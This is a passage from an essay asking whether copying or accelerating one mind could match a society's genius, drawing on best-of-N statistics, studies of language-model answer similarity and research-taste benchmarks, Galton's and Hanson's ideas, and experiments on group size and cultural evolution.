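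Copies of one mind are not independent, however. They have the same knowledge, habits and blind spots, so their attempts will tend to be good or bad together. We can write the quality of copy *i*'s attempt as

*x*ᵢ = √*r* · *s* + √(1 − *r*) · *e*ᵢ,

where *s* is a part that all the copies share, and *e*ᵢ is a part that belongs to copy *i* alone. Both have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and any two attempts then have a correlation of *r*. Choosing the best copy does nothing to improve *s*, because every copy has the same *s*. The laboratory can only benefit from differences in *e*ᵢ, so the expected gain is the gain for independent attempts multiplied by √(1 − *r*). The table gives the result in standard deviations.

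| Correlation between attempts | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.8, a million copies gain 2.2 standard deviations, about as much as 40 independent minds would. Adding more copies helps so little that the laboratory would need nearly 10^27 to match a million independent minds.

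The gain is also measured from the programmer's own average. Suppose a genius's attempts vary as much as hers but are three standard deviations better on average. The best of 100 independent attempts by the genius would then be about 5.5 standard deviations above the programmer's average, better than the best of a million independent attempts by the programmer.

These results assume that every pair of attempts has the same correlation, that somebody can tell which attempt is best, and that the quality of attempts follows a bell curve. The bell curve may be the wrong shape. *Scientific Creativity* argues that an idea has to meet several conditions at once to be creative, and that these conditions multiply rather than add. Most ideas would then have almost no creative value, and a very few would have an enormous amount.

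Having many projects helps more when their potential has a skewed distribution. In the physicists' model, where the logarithm of *p* follows a bell curve, the best of 100 independent projects has about 11 times the potential of a typical one, and the best of a million has more than 100 times. Correlation would still reduce this benefit. If a million projects correlated at 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, the best would have about eight times the typical potential, less than the best of 100 independent projects.

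### How alike one person's guesses are

Nobody has copied a person, but researchers can ask the same person the same question many times. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) uses data from a competition at Dutch casinos. Over three years, visitors made about 1.2 million guesses at the number of objects in a container shaped like a champagne glass, with a €100,000 prize for whoever came closest. Many people guessed several times.

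The average of one person's guesses was only slightly more accurate than a single guess. Averaging five or ten guesses by one person was less accurate than averaging one guess from each of two people. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that averaging even an infinite number of guesses by one person would be only about as accurate as averaging guesses by two people, because each person's guesses share a bias. Someone who overestimates the size of the container will do so in every guess, and averaging can't remove that error. After the researchers removed the effects of learning, this bias varied about twice as much from person to person as the random noise did within one person's guesses.

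Averaging guesses helps when their errors cancel out, whereas a search for a great idea needs only one exceptionally good attempt. Both depend on how much the attempts differ, and the casino data give some idea of this. The correlation between a person's two guesses was above 0.8 when they were entered at the same time and about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart.

If the programmer's creative attempts behaved in the same way, a few weeks of living separately before starting work would raise the expected best of a million copies from 2.2 standard deviations to 3.4. At a million times normal speed, those weeks would take a couple of seconds. But the evidence comes from guessing the number of casino chips in a glass, which takes little imagination. The players also chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't. Still, giving the copies different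 experiences takes so little time that the laboratory should certainly try it. If it runs identical copies on identical inputs with no randomness, they will all do the same thing, and a million copies will produce nothing that one wouldn't.

### How alike language models' answers are

Language models choose each word partly at random, so a million runs of the same model won't all produce the same poem, but the poems may still be similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 is the highest possible similarity. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the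 same request was above 0.8. For answers to unrelated requests, it was between 0.1 and 0.2.

Answers from different models were almost as similar to one another, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models from the same family produced the same one, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." They also asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

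Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these comparisons make the models look more repetitive than they are, because any two sensible answers to one request will be more alike than answers to two different requests. They found that answers expressing different ideas about the same topic, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of about 0.7. The models' answers were still more alike, passing 0.8 two to three times as often as those pairs did. But the similarity scores don't measure how closely the answers' quality is correlated, so we can't put 0.8 into the formula for the best of *N* attempts.

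A simpler way to measure repetition is to count ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent of the answers used a river. They also found 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Of these, 26 appeared only in the 132 answers that listed several metaphors, and in none of the 617 that gave just one. This suggests a weakness of copies that work separately. They can't know that hundreds of others have also thought of a river, whereas a mind writing a list can see what it has already written and avoid repeating it.

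It isn't clear that people would do better. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received.

Researchers have tried several ways to make models' answers more varied. Jiang and colleagues increased the randomness with a method called min-p sampling, but 61.2 per cent of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p had never been shown to increase variety. They changed the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. This nearly tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread. Among the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the number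 of different ideas, weighted by how common each was, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, so the wording may have varied more than the ideas.

Jiang and colleagues think companies will also have to change how they train models. Models that learn different things should have different blind spots, but models from different companies are still similar, so training them separately is not enough. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may use much of the same data, or train on text that other models wrote. The laboratory could avoid this similarity by having its copies of the programmer study different subjects, but the copies would gradually become different minds, and the laboratory would no longer be relying on copying alone.

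### Recognising the best attempt

Varied copies help only if the laboratory can identify the one that succeeded. This is easy with a verifier, such as a proof checker or a good set of software tests. In fields that have one, *Large Language Monkeys* found that higher coverage led directly to better results. Where no automatic check existed, researchers chose an answer by majority vote or with a model trained to predict which answers people would prefer, and both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

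A vote is especially bad at finding genius. If one copy in 10,000 has the right idea, the other 9,999 will outvote it.

A judge that makes only occasional mistakes may not be good enough either. Suppose a million copies attempt a problem, 100 succeed, and the judge recognises every success but also accepts one wrong answer in 100. The judge will accept the 100 right answers and about 10,000 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has a 1 per cent chance of being right. Adding copies doesn't improve that chance, because the wrong answers increase as fast as the right ones.

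When attempts vary in quality, the accuracy of the judge limits the gain in a similar way. If the judge's scores have a correlation of *c* with real quality, then the attempt with the highest score can expect to gain only *c* times as much as the true best. The judge's accuracy in comparing two attempts at a time is

1/2 + arcsin(*c*)/π.

A judge who picks the better of two attempts 60 per cent of the time therefore has a *c* of about 0.31. Choosing from a million independent attempts, this judge would gain 1.5 standard deviations, about as much as a perfect judge would gain with ten. If the attempts had a correlation of 0.8, the gain would fall to 0.7, about what a perfect judge would gain with two or three independent attempts.

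Sixty per cent is a realistic figure for some kinds of work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The model Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree on about 77 per cent, which corresponds to a *c* of 0.75. With that accuracy, the gain from a million independent attempts would be 3.6. These figures measure agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will matter.

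Models also have trouble choosing among their own ideas. In *rTaste* (2026), an agent proposed five small experiments and named its favourite, and three language models then assessed them. The favourite was rated best more often than a random choice would have been, but there was no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first.

### A test of experimental judgement

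Judgement about experiments is easier to test than judgement about proposals, because researchers can run the experiments and see what happens. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this judgement on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test chooses an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next, but writes no code. A second model, the same in every run, carries out the experiments. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

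Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, and gave them the same computing budget and assistant. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the researchers used the best attempt as the standard for comparison. They then tested 20 models, most of them six times on each problem.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a laboratory could buy 32 runs for the price of one human attempt and keep the best.

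It could do this because TasteVal gives the researcher a quick and reliable score after each experiment. To see how much the score mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it in four of the problems and didn't tell the models how their work would be marked. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, the drops could be due to chance. The comparison with human experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores. Still, the drops are what we would expect if good judgement is harder without a verifier, and most important research problems don't have one.

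The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. The strongest human researchers first measured how much the score changed when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This mistake becomes more serious as the number of copies grows, because the highest of a million noisy scores probably comes from an attempt that was lucky as well as good.

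To look for original ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to sort 540 of the models' final submissions by how much they added to published work. Some followed an existing recipe, others combined known methods or changed one of them, and none contained a major new component. The same was true of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. But none of the human experts' submissions contained a major new component either, so the problems may not have required one. Every researcher, human or machine, also received a problem that somebody else had chosen, but choosing the right problem may be a large part of genius.

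TasteVal also measures a kind of efficiency that copying can't replace. Each researcher runs one experiment at a time and can use its result to design the next. Forty separate copies with one hour of computing each would use as much computing as one researcher with 40 hours, but each copy would have to stop after an hour, without knowing what the other 39 had found.

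## How large a population it takes to find a genius

Chiang argues in his *New Yorker* essay that major innovation depends on choosing from a huge number of different minds. Copying the programmer still leaves the laboratory with only one mind to choose from. Only about one person in several thousand can earn a doctorate in physics, so a laboratory might have to create several thousand artificial minds of human ability to get one that could. Ambitious projects are even more selective. The Manhattan Project drew on the populations of two continents, and today's best laboratories recruit from the whole world. Chiang concludes that a laboratory might need billions of artificial minds to match the innovation of the human race.

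This treats creating minds like recruiting people. It assumes that artificial minds would vary as people do and that the laboratory would have to find each genius separately.

### One in a million

The statistics behind the argument go back to Francis Galton's *Hereditary Genius* (1869). Galton, who later founded the eugenics movement, assumed that ability follows a bell curve and divided men into grades of equal width, each about 0.7 standard deviations. By his figures, one man in 64 belongs to grade D, one in 413 to E, one in 4,300 to F and one in 79,000 to G, while one in a million is above G. Each step up multiplies the population needed by more than the step before. Finding an F means searching about ten times as many men as finding an E, and finding a G means searching about 18 times as many as finding an F.

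Galton's numbers depend on ability following the bell curve, and nobody has checked whether it does as far out as one in a million. He nevertheless wrote that they "depend on no uncertain hypothesis". He had no test of ability, so he judged it by reputation. He called a man "eminent" if only one in 4,000 reached his position, and "illustrious" if he was more like one in a million. His biographer, the statistician Karl Pearson, doubted in *Life of Francis Galton* that the eminent men were so rare. As he reread Galton's lists, one in 500 seemed a fairer estimate, and by the end of the book he wondered whether it was more than one in 100.

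Pearson also reproduces Galton's evidence that the gaps between people widen at the top. Among 200 candidates in two years of Cambridge's mathematics examination, the top candidate scored over 2,000 marks more than the runner-up, while 157 mediocre candidates fell within a range of that size. If research is like this, a project that hires the second-best mind but not the best may lose a great deal.

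Genius may also be rare because it requires several traits at once. The psychologist David Lykken, in *The Genetics of Genius*, writes that every acknowledged genius seems to have had good general intelligence along with other gifts that strengthened one another. He suspects that exceptional mental energy is as essential as intelligence. If genius required three unrelated traits, each found in one person in 100, one person in a million would have all three. But Lykken notes that mental abilities tend to go together, so the combination would be less rare than one in a million.

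Suppose one mind in a million is a genius. A million different minds would then contain one genius on average, with a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Three million would have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. A country of 70 million people would have about 70 geniuses, and a world of eight billion would have about 8,000. A million copies of the programmer would count as only one mind in this calculation.

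*Emergenesis* (Lykken, Bouchard and colleagues, 1992) argues that some traits depend on a particular configuration of genes and not on a simple sum of their effects. Identical twins share the whole configuration, but parents and children do not, so these traits tend not to run in families. The paper also suggests, more speculatively, that genius is one of these traits. If so, a laboratory couldn't find geniuses by looking among the relatives of other geniuses, but a copy of a genius, like an identical twin, would keep the configuration intact.

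The opposing view is that exceptional people just have more of the advantages that everyone has. Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking positively*, tested this using the records of three million 18-year-old Swedish conscripts, including about 360,000 pairs of brothers and 9,000 pairs of twins. They found that the same genetic and environmental factors explain both high intelligence and differences within the normal range. But they counted the top 5 per cent as highly intelligent, which is 50,000 people in every million. They accept that such methods can't reach Galton's one in a million, so Lykken could still be right about genius.

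### Talent that never develops

Chiang's headcount also includes many people who never had a chance to become scientists. The research group Opportunity Insights reports that American children who are among the best in their class at mathematics at about age eight are much more likely to become inventors, but only if their families have high incomes. Children from low-income families who score in the top 5 per cent are no more likely to become inventors than affluent children who score below average. Alex Bell and colleagues, who did the research, call such children "lost Einsteins". Rich and poor students at the most innovative universities go on to patent at similar rates, which suggests that much of the loss happens in childhood.

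*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) studied a more select group than patent holders, the 4,710 teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants solve six hard problems for up to 42 points, and each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications later in life and 4.3 per cent more citations. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best departments. That figure is based on very few people, since only about nine of the contestants won a Fields Medal.

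Agarwal and Gaule then compared contestants who had the same score but came from different countries. Those from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer publications than those from high-income countries and received 56 per cent fewer citations. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics. Some may have preferred better-paid careers, or may have trained harder for the contest and so had less ability than their scores suggest. But by the time they competed, they had all overcome most of the obstacles that stop a poor child from becoming a mathematician.

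Many others never get that far. High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's population but supplied 64 per cent of the gold medallists, about ten times as many per person as the rest of the world. The rules exaggerate this difference, because each country can send only six contestants, so India gets no more places than Luxembourg. Still, the search for talent clearly doesn't reach everyone.

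This matters for Chiang's estimate because a laboratory could give every artificial mind a good education. If one person in a million could be a genius, but only a tenth of those people get the chance, a world of eight billion people would have 800 working geniuses. A laboratory that educated every mind well could match that with 800 million minds, which is a tenth as many but still an enormous number.

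### Finding a genius once

Copying could save far more. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy run by emulated human brains, which he calls ems. An employer trains one em to do a job and then copies it as often as necessary. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he said that most ems would descend from a few hundred humans. If those were the best 800 of eight billion people, each would be one in ten million.

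Suppose a project needs 10,000 one-in-a-million minds. If it has to find each one separately, it needs a population of ten billion. If copies will do, it can search three million minds, very probably find one genius, and make 9,999 copies. Ten thousand copies of one genius are probably less useful than 10,000 different geniuses, but finding a few dozen different geniuses to copy would still take a population of only tens of millions.

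Copying also changes when variation is useful. Hanson writes that employers would want ems to vary a lot during training but very little at work. A trainee who fails wastes one course of training, but one who succeeds brilliantly can be copied to produce a million workers. For the same reason, a laboratory looking for genius should accept strange candidates even though they will probably fail.

Employers might not choose to copy geniuses, however. A critical review on the economics website Econlib (2016) suggests that ems would mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. Hanson also expects ems to be workaholics, and he thinks innovation would matter less to their economy than to ours. His few hundred originals might therefore be excellent employees but include no one as creative as Newton.

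Hanson's scenario avoids the need for billions of minds only by copying someone better than the average programmer, which means the laboratory should have scanned someone else.

### What the search would cost

If the laboratory can scan people, much of the search is already done, because some people have already shown genius. If it has to create the minds itself, it must also run all the ones that don't become geniuses. Giving three million minds 20 years each to develop would take 60 million years of thought. At a million times human speed, 20 years pass in about ten and a half minutes, so a thousand machines could finish the search in 22 days. But Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, so the faster search would be no cheaper. The laboratory would have to pay for the search only once, though. If it then ran a million copies of the genius for 60 years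 each, the search would account for half the total cost.

Finding a genius also requires recognising one, and people have not been very good at this. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 children with IQs of at least 140, a score that about four in every thousand children reach. Lykken writes that most had fairly successful lives but none, as far as he knows, would count as a genius. Terman's testers also turned away William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

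Terman's group was too small to test the idea. Even if every genius had an IQ above 140, only one in 4,000 such children would be a one-in-a-million genius, so a group of 1,500 would have nearly a 70 per cent chance of containing none. An IQ test could therefore still be useful for ruling people out, as long as it didn't exclude too many people like Shockley. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang's *Finding Young Einsteins* says we know surprisingly little about how to spot extraordinary scientific talent early, but finds that medals in science olympiads are a strong signal.

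Early recognition matters because a mind may become less adaptable as it gets older. Hanson thinks that ems would become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience, and that employers would prefer scans of young people, who learn better. The laboratory could avoid this problem by saving each mind at 20, letting it live out a career, and going back to the saved version if the career turned out brilliantly. It could also run that version a hundred times in different circumstances to find out whether the first success was luck. This would work best in fields where someone can judge the results quickly.

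Different problems may also need different geniuses. Lykken compares mental talent to athletic talent. Nearly all world-class athletes have unusual general ability, but a world-class distance runner probably could not have become a world-class sprinter instead. A thousand kinds of problem would not require a thousand times as many minds, because the laboratory can look for every kind of genius in the same population. If each kind is one in a million and occurs independently of the others, about ten million minds give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of each of the thousand kinds. The laboratory would have to do much more testing, since it would need to try every mind at every kind of problem. It should also keep the minds that fail, because one of them might have a talent for a problem that nobody has thought of yet.

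### Broken rocket cars

The laboratory wouldn't need to search for a genius if a few small changes could turn the programmer into one. Her brain has nearly the same design as Einstein's. Katja Grace's *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) examines a common argument that starts from this similarity. According to this argument, if the least and most intelligent human brains are almost identical, the range of human ability must be a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so AI that reached the bottom of the human range should pass the top almost immediately.

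Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks the argument is wrong. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. If a car is slow because its fuel tank is broken, a mechanic might fix it in an afternoon, but someone who has just built a first car that goes two miles an hour could be two centuries away from building a rocket car. Similarly, the most intelligent people may be better-made examples of the same design, so we can't infer from the similarity of human brains how hard it is to design a better one.

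Harmful mutations could have this effect in people. New mutations keep appearing while natural selection removes others, so at any time some people carry more than others. Intelligence would then vary from person to person even if the basic design were extremely difficult to improve. Grace also points out that a dead brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of dead brains long ago without quickly surpassing living ones. One reader objected that dead brains lack the most important thing, electrical activity. Grace replied that this was her point, because brains can look alike and still differ in what matters.

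Grace's objection concerns AI that people design from scratch, whereas the copied programmer is already one of the rocket cars. If only mutations separate her from a genius, an engineer who could find and reverse them might have to change very little. Nobody knows whether mutations are the only difference, and Grace claims only that they have a reasonable chance of explaining much of the variation. If Lykken is right that genius depends on a whole configuration of genes, fixing the programmer's faults one at a time might give her excellent health and a good memory without making her a genius. In either case, fixing the faults would mean editing her mind, because extra speed, memory or copies would leave every fault in place.

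### Drawing minds or building them

Chiang's estimate also depends on whether creating artificial minds is like drawing people at random from a population. People differ because each has a new mixture of genes and a different life. A developer who trained the same design on the same data several thousand times would probably get similar models. Even models from different companies gave similar answers when Jiang and colleagues compared them.

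Exceptional minds would be much rarer among artificial minds if these varied less than people do. Suppose they had the same average ability as people but varied only half as much. If ability follows a bell curve, only about one in 10^21 would be as able as the best person in a million, so Chiang's billions would be far too few.

But developers can also raise the average. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, the blogger cowtrix's reply to Chiang, argues against modeling an AI as a person locked in a room. Developers can give a machine-learning model more computing power, whereas a person can't attach a second brain to their own. Developers also don't need to understand the resulting network to make it more capable. The table shows how much a higher average would help if artificial minds varied as much as people do.

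| Average ability of the artificial minds | Share as able as the best person in a million |
|---|---|
| Same as the human average | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 standard deviation higher | 1 in 11,000 |
| 2 standard deviations higher | 1 in 340 |
| 3 standard deviations higher | 1 in 25 |

An improvement of two standard deviations would therefore have the same effect as making the population about 3,000 times larger. But the calculation treats ability as a single quantity, and more computing may improve some of the traits that genius needs without improving others. If judgement stayed the same while the other traits improved, the table's estimates would be far too optimistic.

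If developers could raise all the necessary traits together, the lack of variety among models would help. Once the average model was comfortably better than the best person in a million, nearly every model would be, so the laboratory could use the first one it trained.

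## Whether genius needs a society of different minds

Even that first model would get most of its knowledge from other people. Both it and the copied programmer would do physics with equations they had not invented, in notation that took centuries to develop. If genius depends largely on a culture, speeding up or copying one mind increases only part of what produces genius.

### Intelligence outside the skull

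The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar argument in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), which describes the brain as one piece of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken a single language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Children who grow up in the wild don't acquire language at all. Chollet concludes that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, mathematics, computers and the like. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than its own, and reports that he expects progress to continue at a linear pace.

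*Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* explains how a culture can make its members more capable. People multiply more easily with Arabic numerals than with Roman ones, but Chiang wouldn't call them more intelligent for it, just as someone with a wrench isn't stronger than someone with pliers. Calculus helped Newton solve new problems, but it helped later mathematicians more because they could also build on it. Chiang therefore thinks self-improvement happens to civilisations rather than individuals, which is why he expects sped-up versions of Watson and Crick to achieve less than a world full of molecular biologists.

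In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky accepts that children need a culture, but denies that this shows how much of their intelligence the culture contains. The visual cortex also develops badly without light, but nobody thinks light contains the ability to see. Human children have always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without them.

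He then compares people with chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't mean no human can walk on the Moon. A better kind of brain can clearly make an enormous difference. It is less clear what one such brain could do by itself, because hundreds of thousands of people worked on the Moon landings and relied on several centuries of physics. The programmer also has the same kind of brain as everyone else, so the comparison supports building a better mind but provides little evidence about amplifying hers.

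AlphaGo Zero is a more relevant example. Human players had accumulated their knowledge of Go over many generations, and Yudkowsky says that no person could have reinvented it alone and then beaten the best professionals. The program did so in three days. He sees no strong reason why a more general program couldn't do the same for scientific reasoning, since humanity also taught itself without an outside teacher. But AlphaGo Zero could test its ideas by playing against itself, because the rules of Go determine who wins, while humanity had to test its ideas on the world. A mind that spent three days teaching itself biology without experiments would often be unable to tell which of its ideas were wrong.

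Yudkowsky also doubts that people combine their abilities efficiently. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against thousands of people, who discussed the position in a forum led by four chess masters. Kasparov won, and Yudkowsky suspects that the team lost because human speech is slow. Voting on moves may also have hurt the team, since a vote can reject the one good suggestion. Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players, so the match is better evidence about adding thinkers than about doing without a culture.

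Chalmers gave a simpler answer to the psychiatrist Chris Nunn. If intelligence needs a culture, engineers can surround an AI with other intelligent systems, or simulate a cultural environment along with the brain. He admits that this may take more resources. If Chiang is right that it would take billions of minds, it would probably require too many.

Chalmers also replies to Hanson, who objected that rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, and at that rate they would rise only 90 points in 300 years. Chalmers thinks culture may be more powerful, but he sees little reason to expect it to raise a community's intelligence within centuries by as much as the gap between mice and people.

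The laboratory doesn't have to simulate the past, though. The programmer can already read a library, and a language model learns from more human writing than any person could read. Both can learn much of what earlier generations worked out, except for the skills that nobody has written down. But once the programmer has learned what she can from the library, she still needs new ideas, and a society might be much better at producing them than one mind.

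### When several people make the same discovery

Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, and asked whether inventions were inevitable. If they are, a culture that is ready for an idea will produce it no matter which people are alive.

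The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 such cases. In 179 of them, two people had made the same discovery; in 51, three people had; and in 34, four or more had. Merton still believed in genius, and saw a scientific genius as someone who does the work of many others. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had made at least 32 discoveries that others also made, but that it had taken 30 other scientists to make them all.

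Merton's count suggests that a few dozen able and varied minds could replace one Kelvin, but it includes only the discoveries that other people also made. It therefore isn't evidence that they would have made the rest of Kelvin's discoveries.

Simonton argued that chance explains these patterns better than inevitability does. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had already imagined a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. If the average number of hands per apple is μ, the chance that exactly *k* men grab a particular apple is approximately

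μ^*k* *e*^(−μ) / *k*!.

If 1,000 men each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, which stand for discoveries, about 184 apples will have two hands on them, 61 will have three, and 19 will have four or more. These figures are close to Merton's counts of 179 discoveries made independently by two people and 51 made by three, although he found more with four or more discoverers than chance predicts. About 368 apples will have only one hand on them, and 368 will have none. It could therefore be common for several people to make the same discovery even if more than a third of the discoveries within reach are never made.

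Nobody can count the discoveries that people missed, so a thousand apples is only a number that happens to fit. But the example shows how a larger society could help. With five men per apple, only about seven of the thousand would remain untouched. A million copies of the programmer might do much worse if they all looked for discoveries in the same place.

Two people can independently discover calculus, but nobody else would have written *Macbeth* if Shakespeare had died young. This gives some support to Kant's contrast between Newton and Homer, although another playwright might have changed the theatre just as much with different plays.

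### How many people it takes to keep a skill

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that over the following millennia the islanders lost valuable technologies, probably including fishing spears, nets, boomerangs and cold-weather clothing. He thinks this happened because the island had too few people to maintain complex skills.

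In his model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but the results vary, and a few learners surpass the expert. If β measures how much they vary and *N* is the number of learners, average skill changes in each generation by

β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α.

The society needs about 620 learners to avoid losing skill if α is seven times β, and about 1,670 if the skill is harder to copy, so that α is eight times β. Larger populations do better because they are more likely to include an exceptional learner, whom everyone in the next generation can copy. But the benefit grows slowly, since having ten times as many learners adds only 2.3β to each generation's progress.

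Digital minds would change this calculation. An exact copy of the programmer keeps all her skill, so α is zero and even a tiny population can keep everything it knows. But exact copying also makes β zero, so the formula predicts no progress. The copies can improve only if they go on to learn different things.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject Henrich's account of Tasmania. They say that bone points are the only type of artefact that the islanders definitely stopped making. Bone points were easy to produce, and the Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder. Henrich's model also assumes that everyone learns from the best expert, whereas children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. When simulated children copied only a parent, population size made no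 difference to skill.

The evidence from other societies is mixed. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites the anthropologist Dwight Read's examples of small populations with highly complex technologies. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex tools among 40 farming and herding groups. But Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two found that population size mattered. They add that neither of those two accounted for specialisation, which is more common in large societies and gives people more time to practise difficult crafts.

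These criticisms weaken the argument about Tasmania more than the argument for an artificial society. The laboratory can have every newcomer learn from the best expert, or start as a copy of that expert. If large societies do better because their members specialise, the programmer's copies could specialise too.

### Groups that share everything too soon

Experiments avoid some of the problems of archaeology because researchers can choose the size of each group. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues. They put 366 male students into groups of two, four, eight or 16 and showed them how to draw a virtual arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. Each student then made 15 attempts, seeing the rest of the group's designs and scores after each one. Most students began with worse tools than those in the demonstration.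 By the end, the groups of eight and 16 had matched or beaten the demonstrated tools. These two sizes did about equally well, so the advantage of a larger group may level off quickly.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups performed worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered that their method wrongly treats group members as independent. He estimated that a person working alone would have had an 80 per cent chance of making only the arrowhead by the end. If each player has a 20 per cent chance of still making nets, at least one player will do so in 36 per cent of pairs and 97 per cent of groups of 16. A larger group can therefore preserve a skill without making any of its members more skilful. Individuals in larger groups seemed somewhat more likely to make nets, but this could have been chance.

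Seeing more designs can be a disadvantage. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing planes from one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over successive generations only when each person had seen one earlier plane, and then they improved by about as much as when individuals practised alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that more examples overloaded people's working memory. A programmer with a larger working memory might not have this problem.

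*The foundations of the human cultural niche* reports that groups made more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could in the same time. But a group has more total working time than one person, and the laboratory could give the programmer as much time by speeding her up.

A better reason to want a society comes from Derex and Boyd's *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). They asked students to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 participants worked in groups of six. Each participant had 72 attempts at combining three ingredients. Most combinations only earned a score, but one unlocked a new ingredient on path A and another unlocked one on path B. Each path led to a second and third discovery, and players needed the third discovery from both paths to get any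 further.

In half the groups, every player saw all the others' remedies after each attempt. In the other groups, the six players worked in three pairs, and from the 36th attempt players occasionally visited another pair.

| Result | Everyone connected | Three pairs with visits |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third discovery on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Reached the third discovery on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
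| Reached both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups did better at first and reached their best remedies after only 35 attempts on average. Once one player found something good, the others usually copied it, and then nobody wanted to start over on the other path and accept lower scores. The pairs were slower, but they often took different paths and could combine their discoveries when they met. Each condition had only 12 groups, but a difference as large as seven groups to none would arise by chance only about once in 200 experiments.

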